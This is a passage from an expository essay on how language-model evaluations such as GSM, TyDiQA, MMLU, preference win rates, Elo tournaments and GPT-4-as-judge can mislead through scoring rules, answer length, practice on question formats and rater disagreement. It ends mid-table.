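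On GSM the wording of the answer matters less, because the scoring program takes the last number in the response. It can still take the wrong number, such as 20 from "She has 12 left, having started with 20". GPT-4 solved 92.5% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 35.0% when it did not, a gap too large for such errors to explain. Writing out the reasoning changes which problems the model can solve, because it can use each written step in the next one.

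The choice of set-up can change whether a dataset appears to help or hurt a model. After training on FLAN V2, LLaMA 13B solved 11 more of the 200 GSM problems when tested with chain of thought, but 8 fewer when tested with direct answers.

### Short references and long replies

TyDiQA gives partial credit, but its F1 score depends heavily on length. Precision is the share of the response's words that match the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. F1 combines them:

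F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Lake Victoria" and the model replies with a correct twenty-word sentence that includes the name, recall is 2/2, or 1, and precision is 2/20, or 0.1. F1 is therefore 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or 0.18. The name alone would score 1. The wrong answer "Lake Tanganyika" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.5, nearly three times as much as the correct sentence.

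Fine-tuning on ShareGPT lowered LLaMA 13B's F1 score from 43.2 to 30.5. F1 penalizes extra words, so a model that started answering in sentences could lose this much without any of the forgetting that Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspected.

Several of their results support the explanation by length. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca share the same prompts, so training on either should cause about the same amount of forgetting of other languages. But GPT4-Alpaca's responses average 161.8 tokens to Alpaca's 64.6, and the GPT4-Alpaca model scored 7.6 points lower. ChatGPT scored 51.9, below the untuned LLaMA 65B's 56.8, although it beat that model on every other benchmark in the main comparison. And while the base model improved by 13.6 points between 13B and 65B, the ShareGPT model improved by only 1.1. Long replies would hold the score down at every size, whereas forgetting would have to be much worse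 in the larger model to produce this result.

Length does not fully explain the scores, though. Dolly's responses average 91.3 tokens, longer than Alpaca's, yet Dolly raised the score by 3.3 points and Alpaca lowered it by 12.1. The prompt also included one worked example of the expected answer format, so a model that wrote long sentences must have failed to follow it.

Prompt length in the training data fits the results better. FLAN V2, SuperNI, CoT and Dolly have the longest prompts of the twelve datasets, and they are the only four that raised the score. Across all twelve, the rank correlation with TyDiQA, calculated from the published tables, is 0.80 for prompt length and −0.61 for response length. Long prompts often contain a passage, so these datasets may have given the model practice in answering from a supplied text. With twelve datasets that differ in many ways, the correlations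 cannot show which difference mattered.

Rescoring the same responses by whether they contain the reference answer, with separate results for each language, would better distinguish these explanations. If ShareGPT's deficit disappeared, the cause was length. If it persisted in Telugu and Finnish but not in English, the model had probably lost ability in those two languages. If it persisted equally in every language, lack of practice with passages would be the likelier cause.

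### First-token scoring

Researchers usually avoid the extraction problem on multiple-choice tests by scoring the model's token probabilities instead of reading its response. The program counts as the answer whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the first token of its response. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, call this the most common method and cite the original MMLU work as an example. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used the official MMLU script.

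Scoring multiple-choice answers by the probabilities of the option letters suits a model that begins its response with a letter. A chat-trained model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. The letter probabilities then apply to a response the model was unlikely to give, and the most probable letter may differ from the option the model goes on to choose.

Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions and told them to answer with only a single letter. They then used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written response, and compared that option with the most probable first letter.

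| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

First-token scoring understated every model's score, but the error was large only for the two smaller Llama models, at 6.1 and 7.4 points. FLAN V2's lead over ShareGPT on LLaMA 13B was 1.3 points without examples and 3.5 with them. An error as large as those in the two Llama models would be enough to reverse that order, but one the size of the Mistral models' errors would not. The size of the error for ShareGPT is unknown, because Llama 2 Chat had also gone through reinforcement learning and safety training, which the models in the Tülu comparison had not.

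Examples in the prompt can also distort the first token. In a separate test with survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues added a template whose sample answer was C. C was then Llama 2 Chat 70B's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when they instructed the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

Written answers are also more stable than first-token answers under small changes to the question. When Wang, Ma and colleagues shuffled the options in the survey questions, the written answers varied less in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were also more robust to a larger set of changes to multiple-choice prompts, except in one Mistral model, where the two methods were about equally robust.

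Scoring the text of a model's answers also has a drawback, because refusals count as wrong answers. The smallest Llama model declined every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject completely, regardless of what it had learned about the topic. Such refusals don't show up in first-token scoring.

### The gain at larger sizes

Dettmers and colleagues found that tuning on FLAN V2 raised MMLU scores by 9.4 points at 7B, 4.5 at 13B, 1.4 at 33B and 0.5 at 65B. The untuned 65B model still got more than a third of the questions wrong, so if FLAN V2 contained many of the facts it lacked, the gain at that size should have been larger.

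The last two gains are also close to the measurement error. When Dettmers and colleagues repeated the FLAN V2 training with 16-bit instead of 4-bit weights, the score rose by 1.3 points at 33B and fell by 1.4 at 65B. The 16-bit model at 65B scored 62.5, slightly below the base model's 63.4.

These figures make it unlikely that FLAN V2 added much knowledge to a strong base model, but they are less informative about small models. The gain could shrink in larger models because they already knew the facts in FLAN V2, or because they already handled questions with lettered answers well. Distinguishing the two requires changing the amount of practice or the form of the question.

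### Practice on the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data.

They evaluated 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that prepare a model for benchmarks. The developers of Qwen put instruction data into pretraining, for instance, and those of Llama 3 chose their mixture of pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers fitted this equation:

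A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in pretraining. Accuracy starts to rise above chance when log C passes c, and α is the rate of increase. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The last term, ε, is random noise.

The newer models led the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the lead shrank to almost nothing on both benchmarks.

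The team also produced the lead artificially by training copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and a further round of training for both groups removed the difference.

In these experiments, the 100,000 questions may have taught the models facts as well as a format. The team's other approach avoids this problem by changing only the test. In a cloze test, the prompt contains the question but no list of options, so the model does not have to connect an option with a letter. The program picks the answer text that has the highest probability under the model as a continuation of the prompt. When the researchers ran MMLU this way, the newer models had no significant lead.

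Researchers normally run two other benchmarks, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), as cloze tests, and in that format the newer models had no significant lead either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The team concluded that newer models did better on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily because they knew more.

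Lack of practice can even keep a model's score at the level of random guessing. In the older models, MMLU accuracy began to rise above chance at around 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the amount used for the model Pythia 6.9B. After practice on 64,000 questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M.

The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. Practice reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, and 33% on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH. This may be partly because the practice questions mostly had four options. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the newer models' lead may still have been real.

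FLAN V2 provides this kind of practice on a large scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list the original FLAN among the instruction datasets that include or partly derive from benchmark training sets. They also cite work that found small amounts of benchmark-specific data in two chat datasets, Alpaca and the ShareGPT data used to train Vicuna.

The same team tested 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, including Vicuna. The newer models had a similar but smaller lead, which again disappeared after equal practice. The team suggests that developers tuned chat models for human preference in early and mid 2023, then later began to aim for benchmark scores as well. If so, some of the divergence in 2023 reflected developers' priorities at the time.

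A cloze version of MMLU, run on LLaMA 13B before and after training on FLAN V2 and ShareGPT, would test the argument about knowledge directly. Neither Dettmers and colleagues nor Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran one. The nearest substitute in the Tülu results is the closed-book version of TyDiQA, in which the model must recall the answer without a passage or options. At 13B, the base model scored 11.5 and the FLAN V2 model 11.4, and at 7B both scored 9.0. FLAN V2 trains a model to give short answers, so the F1 formula should not have lowered its score. TyDiQA covers many languages and different facts from MMLU, but on this test FLAN V2, the dataset that raised MMLU scores most, added no measurable knowledge.

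### Whether practice should count

One defense of the MMLU gain is that handling a task in its usual format is a useful ability. If a hospital wants to sort 100,000 letters into "urgent" and "routine", and a second program will read the output, the model has to write one of those two words every time. A model that explains its choice in a friendly paragraph would be useless there, however well it understood the letter. A strict scoring rule suits the hospital because a lenient one would hide this fault.

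Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (ICLR 2025) accept much of this reply. They do not regard training on the test task as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could prevent it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, but the organizers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers recommend giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores. This requires suitable training data and a lot of computing. Fine-tuning all their models took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

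The recommendation suits a developer who is choosing a base model to fine-tune. A lead that comes from training on a type of task matters little to that developer, who can add the same training. The hospital has good reason to count the lead if it plans to use a model without further training. Either way, defending the MMLU gain as skill at a type of task means abandoning the original argument, which treated the gain as knowledge.

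A more recent result makes it harder to separate skill from knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks individual facts during pretraining and checks when a model can retrieve each one in six kinds of task. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether a statement was true until late in pretraining.

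A model that could retrieve a fact through one task could not always retrieve it through another. Among facts that the model could already retrieve in some other way, 72.3% became available through multiple-choice questions by the expected step, but only 49.7% through open questions. Because a model can pick out a fact from a list of options and still fail to produce it when a user asks, even an MMLU score free of format errors would be an uncertain guide to what the model can tell someone in conversation.

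## What the preference judgments recorded

Writers on language models use "human preference" for at least four kinds of judgment. A rater may choose between two responses, decide whether a single response is acceptable, or rate it on a scale. A model judge may make any of these judgments in place of a person.

An example from Stanford CRFM shows how preference judgments can depend on the rater and the question asked. Someone asks how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. A two-sentence response suggests washing and air-drying them or using a deodorizer. Another lists seven steps, including baking soda and a night in the freezer. Most raters would probably accept both. If they had to choose, someone who wants ideas would pick the list, and someone in a hurry would pick the shorter response. On a scale, the list might get 5 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. A model judge would also pick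 one, but not necessarily based on what either reader wants.

A choice between two responses records which one the judge preferred but not by how much. If a judge gives one model 7 out of 10 on every prompt and its opponent 8, the model earns 87.5% of its opponent's marks but wins no comparisons. This is one reason FLAN V2's two scores at 13B look so different. GPT-4 gave the model 47.0% of ChatGPT's marks in the QLoRA experiments, but preferred it to Davinci-003 on only 3.2% of prompts in the Tülu study.

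Five datasets appear in both studies: Open Assistant, Alpaca, Unnatural Instructions, Self-Instruct and FLAN V2. GPT-4 ranked them in exactly that order both by marks and by pairwise choices, although the two teams trained their models differently. Its ranking of these datasets therefore does not seem to depend on the form of judgment. This comparison does not show whether people would rank them the same way.

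### Acceptable responses and preferred responses

In the Tülu study by Wang and colleagues, expert raters compared pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which. The two responses appeared in random order, and raters could use Google to check them. Every comparison included Tülu 65B, which the researchers had trained on a mixture of human-written data and responses from OpenAI models. The other model was ChatGPT, the smaller Tülu 7B, or a 65B model trained only on the human-written part of the mixture (FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant).

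The table below shows how the raters ranked the models by acceptability, alongside two automatic scores. The benchmark average is calculated from the published results for MMLU, GSM, BBH, TyDiQA and HumanEval.

| Model | Rank by acceptability | Benchmark average | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | 70.1 | 83.6 |
| Tülu 65B | 2 | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| 65B, human-written data only | 3 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
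| Tülu 7B | 4 | 36.2 | 48.6 |

The order of the last two models depends on the measure. Raters found the 65B model's responses acceptable more often than Tülu 7B's, and the 65B model scored at least 14 points higher on each of the five benchmarks. But when GPT-4 compared each model with Davinci-003, Tülu 7B won more often.

A model can fail more often than another and still have a higher win rate if the other is reliable but plain. For example, the first might give 65 acceptable responses out of 100, most of them richer in detail, while the second gives 75, most of them no better than the opponent's. Wang and colleagues interpret their result similarly, describing the 65B model's responses as more likely to be acceptable, if not of high quality.

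However, the two evaluations differ in judge, question and prompts. People judged acceptability on 332 prompts, while GPT-4 judged preference on 805. The raters never saw the 65B human-data model next to Tülu 7B, so they might have shared GPT-4's preference if asked to choose. Having the same raters compare these two models directly would show whether the reversal comes from the question or from the judge.

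The gap in win rates is also fairly small, at 5.2 points. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points between two separate samples of 805 prompts. Wang and colleagues report another set of win rates from AlpacaFarm, a related evaluation tool, where the gap is only 1.8 points (46.5 to 48.3). GPT-4 may have rated the two models about equally, which would still be surprising given their benchmark scores. On acceptability, chance could produce a gap of roughly 7 points with 332 prompts if about 70% of the responses pass. The individual judgments are public through *Tulu Human Evaluation*, a page from AIMS, a lab at Stanford, so other researchers can test the difference prompt by prompt.

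The Tülu paper describes its human evaluation results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, both model and human preferences do not reflect differences in capability that benchmarks reveal. But according to the results section, the human evaluation "largely" correlates with both the benchmarks and GPT-4's preferences.

Two of the three pairs support the results section. Raters preferred ChatGPT to Tülu 65B, and Tülu 65B to Tülu 7B, as the benchmarks would predict. These were easy comparisons because the models in each pair differed greatly in overall strength. The two 65B models give the abstract more support. Their benchmark averages differ by only 0.1 points, but the researchers report that adding responses from OpenAI models greatly improved the human ratings. The raters saw a difference that was not reflected in the benchmark average. That doesn't show that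 the raters missed a difference in capability, and the abstract's wording is too strong for the evidence from human raters.

### How far raters agreed with each other

To check the ratings, Wang and colleagues had two people judge each of about 120 examples. The pairs agreed on acceptability 84% of the time. For preferences, the researchers merged "clearly better" with "slightly better" and gave one point when both raters chose the same option, half a point when only one of them declared a tie, and zero otherwise. The average score was 0.72.

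Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If three quarters of the responses are acceptable, two raters who label at random in that proportion will agree 62.5% of the time. Two raters who choose at random between A and B, with few ties, will average about 0.5. The usual correction is

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Under these assumptions, κ is about 0.57 for acceptability and 0.44 for preference. Acceptability still comes out as the more consistent judgment, by about the same margin as in the raw numbers. Even researchers and students who could look things up often disagreed about which response was better.

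Dettmers and colleagues found a similar level of agreement among crowd workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers compared each pair of responses to the 80 Vicuna prompts and could choose either response or a tie. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of κ for several raters, was 0.42. Agreement was even lower when both models were strong. When the researchers themselves compared ChatGPT's responses with those of their best model, they disagreed with each other about many of them.

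The κ between GPT-4 and the workers' majority vote was only 0.25, compared with 0.42 among the workers. If judges used the three options equally often, these values would mean agreement on 50% and 61% of the comparisons, respectively. By this measure, GPT-4 predicted a worker's choice on a given prompt less well than another worker did.

### A tournament with two judges

Disagreement about single responses might average out over many prompts. To find out, Dettmers and colleagues turned the comparisons into a tournament and gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

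E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

All models start at 1,000. After each match, a model's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E is the model's expected score given the two ratings before the match. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of matches.

The team calculated ratings from the crowd workers' choices and from GPT-4's. It also had GPT-4 compare responses to 953 Open Assistant user messages set aside for testing. Guanaco is the team's name for LLaMA trained on Open Assistant, Vicuna 13B is the LMSYS model trained on ShareGPT, and Bard was Google's chat system at the time.

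| Model | Crowd workers, Vicuna prompts | GPT-4, Vicuna prompts | GPT-4, Open Assistant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Bard | 909 | 902 | – |

Dettmers and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.55 between the workers' and GPT-4's rankings of the models on the Vicuna prompts. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models both judges put in the same order, was 0.43. Almost all of the disagreement concerns Guanaco 7B, which the workers ranked third and GPT-4 ranked last. The published ranks give a Spearman correlation of 0.62 for all eight models, slightly higher than the reported figure, and 0.96 without Guanaco 7B.

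Guanaco 7B should beat ChatGPT in about 63% of matches according to the workers' ratings, but in about 38% according to GPT-4's. On MMLU with five worked examples, Guanaco 7B scored 36.6, while ChatGPT scored 69.9 in the Tülu study. GPT-4's ratings therefore ranked this pair in the same order as MMLU, while the workers' ratings reversed it.

The workers also rated Guanaco 7B only 13 points below Guanaco 65B, equivalent to the smaller model winning 48% of matches between the two, although the larger model's MMLU score was 25.6 points higher. In the Tülu study, however, expert raters preferred the 65B model to the 7B one. The experts could look up facts, judged more prompts, and compared models trained on different data. Any of these differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The crowd workers may also have overlooked factual errors.

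Some of the workers' ranking may be noise. Dettmers and colleagues calculated the ±1 point intervals for GPT-4's ratings by recalculating the ratings with the matches in 10,000 random orders. These intervals do not include the uncertainty from using only 80 prompts.

GPT-4 rated its own responses higher than the workers did. Against an opponent rated 1,000, it would win about 73% of matches by the workers' ratings and 88% by its own. GPT-4 may favour responses that resemble its own writing, or its ratings may reflect strengths that the workers missed. The ratings are consistent with either explanation.

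Dettmers and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a cheap and reasonable alternative to human raters, and that the chatbot benchmarks of the time could not be trusted to measure performance accurately. The two conclusions are compatible if GPT-4 can separate good models from bad ones but cannot reliably rank models of similar quality.

### Close and distant opponents

Results from a multilingual study fit this interpretation. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduced the instruction-tuned model Aya, compares people's choices with GPT-4's on 200 prompts adapted from Dolly. Aya's opponents included mT0, a multilingual counterpart of T0 trained on templated data, and Aya Safe, a close variant of Aya.

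| Language | Aya's opponent | GPT-4's agreement with people | Aya's win rate, people | Aya's win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | mT0 | 81.5% | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| English | Aya Safe | 64.0% | 44.0 | 55.5 |
| French | mT0 | 82.5% | 91.0 | 86.5 |
| French | Aya Safe | 58.5% | 43.5 | 54.5 |
| Hindi | mT0 | 70.3% | 66.0 | 87.4 |
| Hindi | Aya Safe | 38.9% | 25.0 | 56.0 |

GPT-4 agreed with people much more often when Aya's opponent was mT0 than when it was Aya Safe. The two versions of Aya are so similar that choosing between them was harder. Ties count as wins for neither model, so a human win rate of 44.0 for Aya does not mean that people preferred Aya Safe. GPT-4 usually gave Aya a higher win rate than people did, perhaps in part because it declared fewer ties.

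These results also add to the limited human evidence about templated data. In all three languages, people preferred Aya to mT0 in about two thirds of comparisons or more. The results also suggest that people would share GPT-4's preference for ShareGPT over FLAN V2, because the gap between those models was so large. They offer much less support for close rankings, such as GPT4-Alpaca's 5-point lead over Open Assistant.

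### Prompts, position and the comparison model

GPT-4's ratings in the tournament depended on the prompts. It rated ChatGPT 8 points below Vicuna 13B on the Vicuna prompts but 79 points above it on the Open Assistant prompts, and ChatGPT rose from fifth place to second. Open Assistant's messages are in many languages, while Vicuna was trained only on English data, which may explain some of the change. Each set of prompts samples a different population of requests, so neither gives the true order.

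GPT-4's tendency to favour the first response could also change the outcome of a close comparison. Guanaco 65B received 96.7% of ChatGPT's marks when ChatGPT's response came first and 101.9% when its own came first, so a researcher who used only one order would have ranked it slightly below or slightly above ChatGPT depending on which they chose. The effect was larger for FLAN V2 at 13B but could not change the ranking, because that model trailed far behind in both orders. GPT-4's own responses were an exception, receiving 119.4% of ChatGPT's marks in second position and 110.1% in first.

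Dettmers and colleagues averaged over both orders, which largely removes the effect of order. No similar remedy exists for the choice of comparison model, since every win rate needs an opponent. Wang and colleagues warn that using Davinci-003 as the opponent may reward models too much for avoiding its particular faults and too little for strengths they share with it.

The choice of opponent can even reverse an order. Imagine that the quality of each response is a number that any judge can see, and that three models respond to the same three prompts:

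| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Win rate against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| B | 4 | 9 | 9 | 67% |

Model A has the higher win rate, but B beats A on two of the three prompts and has the higher average quality. Against a comparison model that scored 7 on every prompt, B would win 67% of the comparisons and A would win none. The order changes without any judging error because a win rate records only how often a model scores above its opponent. Comparing every model with every other reduces the dependence on a single opponent, but the ratings still depend on which models are included.

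In the Tülu study, GPT-4 compared Tülu 7B and the 65B human-data model each with Davinci-003, but not with each other. The win rates therefore do not show which model's response GPT-4 would have chosen in a direct comparison.

### Separate ratings for five criteria

Dettmers and colleagues preferred pairwise choices to marks out of ten because nobody had specified what a mark such as 8 meant across different kinds of request. Stanford CRFM addressed the same problem in *HELM Instruct* by defining the scale. Raters judge each response on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each criterion has its own question and five labelled options, scored from 1 to 5.

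The team tested four strong chat models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta. The prompts came from the six sets that Stanford CRFM lists for AlpacaEval and from a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts. Four kinds of evaluator rated every response: Mechanical Turk workers, workers supplied by the company Scale, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The team gave the Mechanical Turk workers a 17-example test and kept those who were within one point of the correct rating more than 85% of the time.

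GPT-4 had the highest score in 10 of the 20 combinations of criterion and evaluator, and was strongest on helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3 had the highest average for understandability and harmlessness, often by a small margin. All the models scored lowest on helpfulness and conciseness. A win rate could not show this shared weakness, because it only measures how responses compare with each other.

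Evaluators still disagreed when they rated each criterion separately. Across all criteria combined, Pearson correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 for individual responses. They disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The model evaluators gave most responses full marks for understandability and judged conciseness more harshly than people did. Some of the disagreement may come from unequal instructions, because the human workers received written guidelines and graded examples that the team left out of the model prompts to save money.

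GPT-4 agreed with the human raters much more closely on average ratings than on individual ones. Its ratings of individual responses had a correlation of 0.66 with those of the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.56 with those of Scale's workers. When the team averaged the ratings within each set of prompts, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. This would be expected if much of the disagreement were random. If errors on different prompts are independent, the typical error of an average over n prompts is 1/√n times the error on a single prompt. Averaging does not reduce a bias that pushes every rating in the same direction, such as a judge's consistent preference for long responses.

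HELM Instruct does not show how these criteria apply to the 2023 divergence, because none of its four models was trained only on templated data. A model trained on FLAN V2 might score well on conciseness and badly on completeness. If so, separate ratings would describe how it differs from a model trained on ShareGPT better than an overall preference would.

### Individual and aggregate preferences

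An aggregate win rate also doesn't show how preferences vary between people. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons. Every rater might prefer it on the same 60% of prompts, perhaps because it is good at recipes and bad at code. The win rate would be the same if 60% of raters preferred it on every prompt and the other 40% never did, because they disliked its manner. In the first case, a developer could improve the model's coding. In the second, it might be better to let users choose between two styles.

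Combining several people's choices can also produce a result that no single person holds. Imagine three raters who rank a brief response, a detailed one and a humorous one:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Humorous |
| 2 | Detailed | Humorous | Brief |
| 3 | Humorous | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three raters prefer the brief response to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed to the humorous, and two prefer the humorous to the brief. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. An Elo rating gives each model a single number, so it always produces an order, even when the group's preferences have no consistent order.

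None of the 2023 studies shows that such circles affected its ranking. But individuals clearly differed a lot. Dettmers and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority vote of the crowd workers, which counts a two-to-one majority the same as a unanimous vote. GPT-4 could therefore disagree with the majority and still agree with a third of the workers. Reporting how often each worker preferred each model would show whether disagreement came from a few divisive prompts or from groups of people with different tastes.

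### From "preferred" to "more helpful"

People often take a higher win rate as evidence that a model is more helpful. This assumes that the test prompts resemble what users ask, that judges want what users want and can tell whether a response would work, and that a result against one opponent carries over to other comparisons.

The assumption about prompts is doubtful for the 80 Vicuna prompts, which GPT-4 generated. It is more plausible for the InstructGPT comparison, which used requests from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors who judged the responses had not sent those requests. A customer might need a product description short enough for a small label, and a contractor who did not know about the label could reasonably prefer a fuller one.

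Judges also rate responses without having to act on them, so they usually don't find out whether advice on something like fixing a leaking tap works. The Tülu raters could search for information, which makes their judgments better evidence of accuracy than a quick impression. However, this applies to only three pairs of models, and most of the published win rates come from GPT-4, which could not try the advice either.

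Most of these doubts do not undermine the inference that templated models are less helpful for open-ended requests. OpenAI's contractors, the expert graders in the Self-Instruct study, the raters who compared Aya with mT0, and GPT-4 in two forms of judgment all preferred other models. The opponents differed, and the margins were usually wide. If templated models were just as helpful for these requests, it would take an unusual combination of errors to produce this result. Models trained on different kinds of chat data often have close ratings, so the choice of prompts, judge or opponent could determine which appears more helpful.

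The main defence of preference judgments is that open-ended requests have no single correct answer. In an example from Stanford CRFM, someone asks for a weekend activity and the reference answer suggests playing sports. A response that recommends dinner with friends may be just as good, but a program that counts shared words will give it a very low score. Adding more references does not solve this, because nobody can list every good answer. Helpfulness also depends partly on what the person wants, so a measure that ignored people's judgments would miss part of what makes a response helpful.

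This is a good argument for using judges, but not for reducing their judgment to a single choice between two responses. Acceptability ratings and HELM Instruct's five criteria need no reference answer either, and both record failures that a win rate does not show. The argument also does not apply to every request, since a program can run the code a model writes and a rater can look up a date. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using preference judgments only as one part of a broader evaluation.

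## Answer length and the model judge

In the Tülu study, Wang and colleagues measured the average number of unique tokens per response for each 13B model, counting repeated tokens within a response only once. Across the models, this average predicts the win rate under GPT-4's judgments almost perfectly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.96. Pearson correlation reflects the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

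The researchers then built a "dummy evaluator", a program that picks whichever of two responses has more unique tokens and cannot tell whether either is correct. They used it to calculate a win rate for every model in the study and plotted the results against the win rates GPT-4 assigned as judge. The dummy's win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's, but the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that the dummy's win rates account for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

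The plot compares averages, so it does not show that GPT-4 chose the same responses as the dummy. If both preferred a model on 70% of prompts, they could still disagree on up to 60% of prompts. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, given how well it does on other tasks, but concluded that token count was an important part of its preferences.

### What the correlation can mean

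Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One model writes "Blot it and add salt", another writes a full paragraph, and GPT-4 picks the paragraph. GPT-4 may favour long answers whatever they contain, in which case it would also pick a paragraph padded with the history of wine. Or it may have picked the paragraph for useful information that the short answer lacks, such as a warning to keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain is gone. Length may also be a by-product of training on chat data, which could teach a model both to write at length and to give good advice, and GPT-4 might reward only the advice.

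Across the twelve training sets, average response length has a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with win rate, calculated from the published tables. All three explanations predict a strong correlation, and comparing more datasets would not distinguish between them, because datasets with long responses also differ from the rest in many other ways.

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of length, content and training data on the judge's preferences. Padding an answer without adding information tests whether length alone makes the judge prefer it. Asking one model for more or less detail changes length and content together but holds the training data fixed. Comparing answers of equal length from models trained on different data tests whether the data matter apart from length. People also need to judge the same pairs of answers, since a preference for longer answers is an error in the judge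 only if people don't share it.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated statistically what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. With the differences between model and baseline written as single symbols, the predicted probability that the tested model wins on prompt x is

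P = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d ÷ s) + ψ · γₓ)

where logistic(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The three terms stand for the model, the length and the prompt:

- θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- d is how much longer the tested model's response is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's decisions about this model.
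- γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

The team first estimated the difficulty of each prompt from all the models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They then fitted θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model would not change the older scores. The regression can estimate φ because a model's responses vary in length relative to the baseline's. φ is positive if a model tends to win when its response is relatively long and lose when it is relatively short.

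To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the remaining predictions over all the prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ)

Suppose an imaginary model has θ = −0.6 and φ = 1, and ψ · γₓ is 0.1 for a given prompt. If the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The terms add up to 0.26, which gives a 56% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. If the response were one standard deviation shorter, the sum would be −1.26 and the chance 22%, and removing the length term would raise it to the same 38%.

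Dubois and colleagues tested the method by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for a concise answer or for as much detail as possible. These are three of their six models:

| Model | Concise, raw | Standard, raw | Verbose, raw | Concise, controlled | Standard, controlled | Verbose, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
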